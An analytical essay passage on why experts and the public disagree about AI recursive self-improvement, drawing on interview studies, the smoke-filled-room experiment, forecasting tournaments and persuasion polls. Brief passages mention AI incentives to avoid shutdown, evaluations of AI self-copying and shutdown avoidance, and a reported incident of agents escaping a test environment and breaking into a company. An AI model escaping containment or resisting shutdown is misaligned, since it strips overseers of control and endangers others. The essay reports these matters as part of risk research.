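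Of the 25 participants, 20 ranked automated research among the top risks and 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. These people weren't complacent about AI, and they had evidently thought about the idea before doubting it.

Hardly any participants rejected recursive self-improvement itself. Field and colleagues report in one place that two participants clearly dismissed it, and in another that all but one accepted the possibility. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, with each round faster and better than the last, until the process no longer needs people. They didn't specify a timescale, so a participant could have accepted the possibility while expecting the process to take decades.

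Most participants from companies thought that gradual improvements would lead to automated AI research, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas. All the participants at leading companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement, and that these discussions were encouraged. Academics often said they had given it little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

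Karger and colleagues, by contrast, had found larger differences within groups than between them when they asked economists, AI company staff and others about economic growth. The interviews suggest that where people work may matter more to their views on recursive self-improvement. Even so, the interviewees didn't divide neatly by workplace. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a leading company expected gradual change and objected to treating self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working.

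The sample was not random. Field and colleagues found ten participants through recommendations from other participants or through contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. They found another seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. They looked for people who disagreed with each other, but researchers with no interest in the subject were unlikely to take part. The study may therefore overstate how many AI researchers accept recursive self-improvement or worry about automated research.

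The groups also differed in seniority. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, while all seven people from the leading companies were research scientists. With groups this small, a few different volunteers could have changed the pattern.

The counts are approximate too. Field alone sorted the transcripts into themes, so nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. Anthropic's Claude classified the participants' positions for the study's charts, including the one showing how seriously they took the risk. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves, but according to the main text, only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to do so.

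### Why companies and universities disagree

Academics told Field and colleagues that people in their workplaces are sceptical because AI has failed for decades to deliver what was promised and because peer review rewards criticism. One professor said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that raising the subject meant risking "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. A company researcher had the impression, from outside academia, that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding.

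People with experience at the companies said they had seen the evidence for themselves, though outsiders can't check any evidence the companies keep private. One former employee described colleagues who remembered what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and the objections people had made at the time, which had since proved false. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that such people should see a breakthrough coming sooner than anyone else, because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, not on what the average researcher knows.

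Some participants thought the companies attract "deep believers" from universities. This could divide opinion between companies and universities even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion, and companies recruit 15% of them but only 5% of the rest. Believers would then make up about 56% of the recruits but only 28% of the researchers who remain.

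| | Believers | Others | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Join a company | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| Stay at a university | 255 | 665 | 28% |

If believers were more likely to join AI companies in the first place, an interviewer would find that most company researchers were believers and most academics were not, even if working at a company had taught nobody anything. To find out whether working at a company does teach people something, an interviewer would have to ask the same people before and after they changed jobs. The four former company employees had mixed views about how clear the path to automated research was. If they had based their opinions on evidence inside the companies, they might be expected to keep those opinions after leaving. But four people are too few to tell, and those who leave may have been less convinced to begin with.

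Scepticism may also differ between countries. A professor from China said that when they write about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, people don't think it is possible. They added that Chinese AI companies concentrate on making money from applications. Some participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. Field and colleagues treat this as speculative because they had so little data. If the difference is real, where people live and work probably influences what they believe, but we can't tell from this whether people in Beijing or San Francisco are closer to the truth.

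### The smoke-filled room

People can also influence one another by saying nothing. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in questionnaires.

| People in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% of students |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |
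| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students |

According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, nobody in the other five groups of students reported the smoke even after it had filled the room. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes Latané and Darley's description of the students who sat with the actors. Nine of the ten stayed for the full six minutes. They coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working on their questionnaires.

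If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, regardless of what the others did, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25³ = 98% of groups. The actual figure was 38%, so the students must have influenced one another a great deal. The samples were small, however. If one student in ten reported the smoke, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%, though even 45% is well below the 75% of students who reported it when alone.

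Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, so each tried to appear calm while watching others who were doing the same. Latané and Darley thought it more likely that seeing calm people made the students stop thinking the smoke was dangerous. The students' own accounts, which Grace (2021) quotes, fit Latané and Darley's explanation. Those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. But nearly all the students claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room, so they may not have understood their own behaviour.

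The two explanations imply different behavior from AI researchers. If researchers are afraid of looking foolish, they should be more willing to predict rapid self-improvement anonymously than in public. If their colleagues' calm has convinced them that nothing is happening, they should be just as doubtful in private as in public. Only Yudkowsky's explanation, the fear of looking foolish, matches pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group privately share a view but each wrongly thinks the others don't.

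### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Most alarms are false, so he considered an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody needs to feel embarrassed about leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. In his view, every sign short of AGI itself would be open to argument. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute he co-founded, quotes his warning that people who waited for an undeniable sign would act too late "to help much, in the best case".

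He supported this with examples of inventors who were surprised by their own success. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one.

These forecasts were badly wrong, but people can make such errors without being biased. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared predicting breakthroughs to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need 20 more. If breakthroughs are similarly unpredictable, a sensible forecaster will often say that one is decades away shortly before it happens. This also supports Yudkowsky's view that there will be little warning.

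Yudkowsky also described a conference at which most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the *least* impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other expected AI to stay below 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, the best score was between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had been saying what the audience approved of and had no real model of future progress.

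The panelists' silence has other explanations. Finding the exact limit of what is possible is much harder than identifying something far beyond it. Someone can be certain that nobody will run a marathon in one hour in the next ten years, yet struggle to name the slowest time that nobody will achieve in the next two. Yudkowsky also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present, and that the panelists knew he might have his company do whatever they named.

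### How groups become concerned

Grace agreed that shame about appearing afraid could make people less cautious, but doubted that they needed a fire alarm to overcome it. People often ignore real alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the participants who were with actors still stayed in the room. Grace suspected that alarms save lives mainly by waking people or alerting those elsewhere in the building.

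She thought concern usually builds up through conversation. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees and a third goes to look. Scientists and governments became concerned about the ozone layer and about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and as far as she knew, no single event had convinced everyone in either case.

The process can depend heavily on a few people. Suppose ten people are in a smoky room. One leaves as soon as she smells smoke, another leaves once one person has left, a third once two have left, and so on, until everyone is out. If the woman who leaves first is absent, the other nine stay. Their fears are the same in both cases, so an observer could easily overestimate how much the two groups' beliefs differ.

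Grace also questioned whether the students in groups were the ones making a mistake, since there was no fire. Three people who all seem unconcerned have more evidence between them than one person alone, and people on their own may overreact. An experiment with harmless smoke can't show that groups underreact to real danger. She added that people find it as hard to wear a cape in public or to start dancing before anyone else, so they may be afraid of standing out rather than of looking frightened. If so, a researcher surrounded by believers would find it just as hard to express doubt.

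One reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that she had mostly shown how rare fire alarms are. Yudkowsky could agree, because he was worried about exactly that lack of alarms. Grace answers this in the essay by pointing out that people build fire alarms and could build something similar for AI by agreeing in advance what they will do when a particular thing happens. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, people might also need to practise responding to an agreed signal for AI.

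### Whether researchers hide their views

A survey could test for pluralistic ignorance by asking AI researchers how likely they think rapid self-improvement is and having them guess the average answer. If the average answer was 30% but the typical guess was 10%, researchers would be underestimating how likely their colleagues thought it was. Telling them the true average might make them more willing to say what they think.

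The available evidence is less direct. The PhD student who feared seeming like a crackpot shows that some researchers expect others to mock them. But when Field et al. asked participants about their colleagues' views, most said they were similar to their own. If there had been pluralistic ignorance, participants would have thought their colleagues disagreed with them. Many participants worked at companies where people discuss the subject openly, though, so they were probably the researchers least likely to misjudge their colleagues.

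AI Impacts doesn't publish its survey answers under respondents' names, so respondents had little reason to fear ridicule. Yet in 2023 nearly half of them thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely wrong than right. This suggests that many researchers' doubts are sincere. The result doesn't rule out Latané and Darley's explanation, in which other people's calm changes what a person privately believes.

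Yudkowsky thought that social pressure affected such surveys anyway. In 2016, researchers already gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, and he blamed this partly on a sense of which answers were socially desirable. Commenters offered a simpler explanation based on the order of the questions. The researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. To be consistent, they may have felt they had to give an even later date for all occupations, which would have little to do with wanting to look sensible.

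### Who gains from which answer

Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers have an obvious conflict of interest, because their careers, funding and shares depend on developing AI without restrictions. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. As an example, he says that after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about its effect on AI research funding.

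The risk researcher Seth Baum distinguishes between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which serves other ends, such as avoiding regulation. He also suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. The distinction is useful but hard for outsiders to apply, because someone defending a company's profits can make the same argument as someone trying to find the truth.

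These interests concern danger more than speed. A company benefits if regulators think AI is safe, but it also benefits if investors think AI is about to become far more powerful. One interviewee, a startup founder, said leading AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and therefore have to manage investors' expectations. Others said the companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Being paid by such a company may therefore make people too optimistic about safety and lead them to expect faster progress than the evidence supports.

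Other groups have mixed interests as well.

| Group | Could gain by expecting rapid self-improvement | Could gain by playing down its speed or danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | investment, more valuable shares | fewer restrictions |
| University researchers | attention, grants for a topical subject | approval from sceptical colleagues and reviewers |
| Groups working to reduce AI risk | donations, influence | respectability with policymakers |

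In a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the University of Texas programme Ethics Unwrapped used the same Sinclair quotation to explain why people at AI companies keep trying to build superintelligence despite the danger. It also cited the hope of riches and glory, reluctance to abandon a costly project, and the fear of missing out, which Oren Etzioni considers the strongest motive. Yampolskiy uses the quotation to explain why people dismiss the danger of superintelligence, whereas the post applies it to people who think superintelligence is possible and want to create it. Since the quotation can be used to explain both attitudes, it isn't evidence of how quickly AI will improve.

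The post says its authors aren't qualified to judge whether superintelligence is possible or near, but it still calls the attempt to build it reckless. Whether the attempt is reckless depends largely on those two questions. Yudkowsky's own rule, that one should show a factual error before explaining it psychologically, applies to the post too.

A person's interests affect how much we can learn from their opinion. A chief executive who predicts rapid progress while raising money might have said the same thing whatever the evidence. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and the company researcher who expected gradual change both went against the culture of their own sector. Such opinions are better evidence of what people have concluded for themselves, but the interviews included too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

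### How respectable the idea has become

Field and colleagues note that the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the most prestigious in the field, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They treated an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility that governments should urgently prepare for, but called the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who was president of AAAI when it convened the sceptical panel of 2009, is also an author.

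Thirteen of the paper's 22 authors list a university, so the subject is no longer confined to AI companies and their supporters. A famous professor can now discuss an intelligence explosion without seeming like a crackpot, though a PhD student who needs a job may still have to be careful. But the authors chose to write together, so the paper doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. Several had worked on the subject for years, and four list an AI company or Microsoft. Some of the paper's evidence comes from AI companies' own reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures of automation to officials and independent auditors, which would make outsiders less dependent on interested parties.

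The idea became respectable more in the way Grace described than in the way Yudkowsky did. Well-known people spoke up over several years, and each made it easier for others to speak. Yudkowsky was right that there would be no universally accepted sign, but many people became willing to speak without one.

If ridicule had been a major cause of doubt about rapid AI self-improvement, agreement should have risen as the idea became more respectable. The AI Impacts surveys showed no clear trend in agreement between 2016 and 2023. The idea had gained prominent supporters by 2023, but much of its gain in respectability came later, so answers to the same question from 2026 would be a better test.

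## Whether information and argument change minds

Once people can discuss rapid self-improvement without embarrassment, more of them will hear the arguments for it. Their doubt should then shrink if it came only from not having heard those arguments, or from a bias that an explanation can correct. An explanation did reduce such a bias with the coronavirus, when three sentences about doubling changed people's guesses about the number of cases. Researchers have tried to change opinions about AI with short articles, long interviews, weeks of debate and a public lecture. They mostly asked about catastrophe rather than speed, so their results are only indirect evidence about doubts over self-improvement.

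### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of what AI experts believed and which ideas from AI safety they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded, but only 87 reached the final third of the survey.

Participants first rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so such a system could presumably do AI research. Before reading the passage, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 27% agreed that existing methods can produce it.

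The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The tool view resembles mechanomorphism, but Field didn't ask how people came to hold it.

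These clusters are patterns in the answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Of the participants, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, even though the statements belong to opposite clusters.

People who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more concerned. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that the risks are overstated, a weak relationship that statistically explains only about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Only 15% of those who knew this idea at least fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

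Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

A handful of participants could also have produced most of the correlation. The average answers for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.57 and 4.71, which suggests that there were only seven. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, where people presumably arrive worried and learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers rated the statement that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged 1, with answers spread about as widely as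 the published percentages imply. In a sample of 90, the correlation would be about −0.2 even if knowledge made no difference to concern within either group.

The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about machine learning. Neither this correlation nor the first shows that ignorance explains the sceptics' doubt or the believers' fear, since people who specialise in one subject usually know less about others.

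The survey's abstract also understates how much the experts knew. It gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. By another figure, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it. Some participants may also know the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

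The reading is the better test because Field assigned it at random. One group read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, another read Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a third read part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. A fourth group read a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. On average, participants were slightly more concerned afterwards, but Field couldn't establish that the readings had caused the change.

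Field takes this resistance as support for robust, distinct worldviews, and adds that people may be defensive. With about 22 people per reading, however, the study could easily have missed a real shift of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, which is very little time to change an expert's opinion.

Some participants gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, because extending Moore's law the same way would eventually predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far below the size of an atom. This participant understood exponential growth but doubted that it would last.

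### What researchers objected to

Field based the nine statements on interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Three-quarters said at some point that people would eventually build something like AGI. Among those who said it would never happen, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress.

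Gates then put two arguments to them. According to one, highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. According to the other, such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. Opinion split on both. The common objections included:

- Engineers will solve these problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Companies will test systems before releasing them.
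- Designers won't give a system an objective that leads to such behaviour.
- People or other AI systems will supervise it.
- Humans don't reliably do what others want either, and society copes.

Most of these are claims about engineering. The last one fits the psychological explanations best, because it implies that an AI could do no more harm than people already do, as though the AI would be about as powerful as a person.

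These interviews are also evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the main reason researchers doubt the danger. People who already knew of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, were only somewhat more likely to accept Gates's first argument. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument when Gates explained it.

When Gates contacted participants again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led to something new at work. So an hour with a well-informed person may do more than a short article. But Gates had no comparison group, participants were reporting back to their interviewer, and a "lasting effect" could include becoming more confident in their doubts.

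Some of these opinions were also easy to change because people hadn't settled on them. Of the 30 researchers who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it would. Field adds that Gates found machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical arguments. The same case may therefore persuade more of them if it is presented that way.

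### Weeks of debate

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and generalist forecasters debated the main threats to humanity. The tournament lasted about four months and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. Few people had changed their minds by the end, when the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

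The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller project in April and May 2023, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks, everyone read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The table gives the median results for each group. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

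| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

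Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and they gave fairly close estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years. But the sceptics expected AI to become the main force in the world in 2450, about four centuries later than the concerned group did.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after AI can do most mental work, as it was among forecasters in METR's pilot study. If powerful AI quickly produced much better AI, a delay of several centuries would be hard to explain. Some sceptics thought a long tail of tasks would still need people, and AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and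 how well society would respond.

Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. Progress on most ordinary AI abilities, and AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, would change their minds even less. A sceptic could therefore reasonably keep doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe even as it passes one test after another.

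The two groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants wanted to know whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI would be observed seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's main question would often not change the other group's views.

### Experiments on the public

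Members of the public have usually thought about AI much less than forecasters have, so information should affect them more. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain across three studies. Some participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

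People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third study, the difference was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In every group, people remained more worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential threats.

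AI Impacts' informal poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person gave an estimate before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

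One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third least effective at raising their estimates. The argument from the speed of AI progress was among the three most effective. Only about 45 people read each argument, so chance could easily change the order.

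In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The counterarguments may have been good, or just knowing that an argument has an answer may be enough to lower someone's estimate.

The least effective of the eleven arguments was that experts give AI a substantial chance of causing extinction, for example 5%. A commenter pointed out that this might lower people's estimates, since the median person's initial estimate was 11%. If so, the people who became less concerned were learning from experts whose estimates were lower than their own.

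Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives much larger effects than comparing their answers before and after. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot in which 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. The material differed from AI Impacts' arguments, and people who have just read a warning may also say they are more worried because that seems to be the expected answer.

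Longer exposure may do more, at least for people who choose it. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper's table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

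| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as we would expect if they learned something new from the event. The experts' result depends on two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the point that models trained on human text might understand human values better.

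Before the talk, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates. If ignorance were the main source of doubt, those who already knew the arguments should have started out more concerned. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on this book, and the researchers were the talk's speaker and moderator. The study also had no comparison group, so the rise could partly reflect a wish to agree with the speaker, even though people answered anonymously.

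Hardly any of this work shows whether the changes last. Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinion on the same occasion that participants encountered the headlines, argument or talk. Gates followed up with participants after several months, but the interviews were with researchers and there was no control group.

Campaigners often want to know what will make people act, rather than what will change their minds. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most promising. It lists exponential growth bias among the obstacles. But someone can fully believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still care more about their child's use of a chatbot.

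The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that people across the political spectrum responded well to a story that began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. The story then described the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. The firm had no control group and was testing how well people received the messages, so the results don't show how much anyone's beliefs changed.

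### Why people moved so little

One possible reason is a deep-seated bias that keeps people from giving enough weight to an argument they understand, just as those who knew about the flood still found the city negligent after being told to avoid hindsight. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post did notice that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out that group's first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

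The concerned participants' views also stayed far from the sceptics', so if resistance to argument is a sign of bias, both groups showed it. Both groups also expected to change their minds if their peers did, which could be conformity or a sensible response to learning that well-informed people had found a reason to change.

Different starting assumptions can explain small changes of mind without any bias. Suppose both groups learn something that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who began at 25% should move to 50%, while someone who began at 0.1% should move only to 0.3%. They have responded equally to the same evidence, though the first looks more open-minded. To get from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

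Measured by the relative change in odds, the two groups moved by similar amounts. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which raised their odds by a fifth. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, which lowered their odds by a quarter. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end.

The groups began from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 33% chance of being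 right. Similar arithmetic can also support concern. If five safeguards all have to work, and each has a 90% chance of working given that the others do, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fail. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on a popular podcast, likewise traces the dispute to people's premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals.

Starting assumptions can themselves be biased, of course, for example if someone expects slow change only because nothing faster has happened in their lifetime.

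The arguments may also be weak. In AI Impacts' poll, a paragraph about music seemed about as compelling as the real arguments, and a list of counterarguments reversed their effect. One commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that when a long, complicated argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, this is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to resist changing their minds, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history.

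Another commenter had pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply cite the record. That explains why the case for concern is long, but needing a long argument doesn't make the case more likely to be true. The superforecasters' judgement isn't decisive either, since they have been slower than experts to foresee AI's progress on mathematics. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the concerned participants, who ended at 20%, so failure to persuade counts against both sides.

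Different starting assumptions are the best explanation for the forecasters, because both groups engaged seriously with the arguments and said what evidence would change their minds. The public's small changes probably have simpler causes, such as brief exposure, noisy answers and arguments that many people found hard to tell from a decoy. Field's survey had too few people per reading to support any of the three explanations.

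These explanations predict different responses to events. The sceptical forecasters generally found theory unconvincing but would change their minds if they saw AI demonstrate dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face attack was such a demonstration, though not the finding about self-copying and shutdown that they had named. If the institute asked the same 22 people again and the sceptics had raised their estimates substantially, it would be hard to argue that an entrenched bias had kept them from changing their minds in 2023.

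## Technical reasons for doubt

Some people doubt rapid self-improvement because they have studied the arguments for it and find them weak. Of the 25 AI researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed, 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. If those reasons are good, we don't need psychology to explain the doubt. The economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher François Chollet and the philosopher David Thorstad have made the best-known cases against an intelligence explosion. Economists have since reduced much of the dispute to the value of one number.

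### Many small advances

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson drew on how economies grow, arguing that most innovation consists of small improvements that thousands of people and companies make, copy and sell to one another. If AI develops the same way, many groups will gradually accumulate useful knowledge, and no single project will leave the rest of the world behind because of one clever idea.

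Yudkowsky replied that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a small change in design can have an enormous effect. He also thought a self-improving AI differs from a company that buys better tools, because the AI is improving the thing that makes the improvements.

Hanson's argument works best against the idea that one project will suddenly take over. An intelligence explosion could instead involve many companies, and small advances can add up quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Sixty-nine successive 10% improvements would have the same effect. If millions of AI researchers could look for such improvements at once, progress could be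 fast without a major breakthrough.

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's point that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation, so machines that help to improve machines are nothing new. Chan and colleagues agree that older technologies had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools, but they think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. A faster chip speeds up only part of a chip designer's job, but an AI that can do the whole job speeds up all of it.

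### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet argued in 2017 that a person's intelligence lies in a system that includes their brain, body, tools, other people and culture. Crivello quotes Chollet's own summary of the argument in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet thought people's surroundings, not their brains, currently limit what they can achieve. If so, a much better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only a little more.

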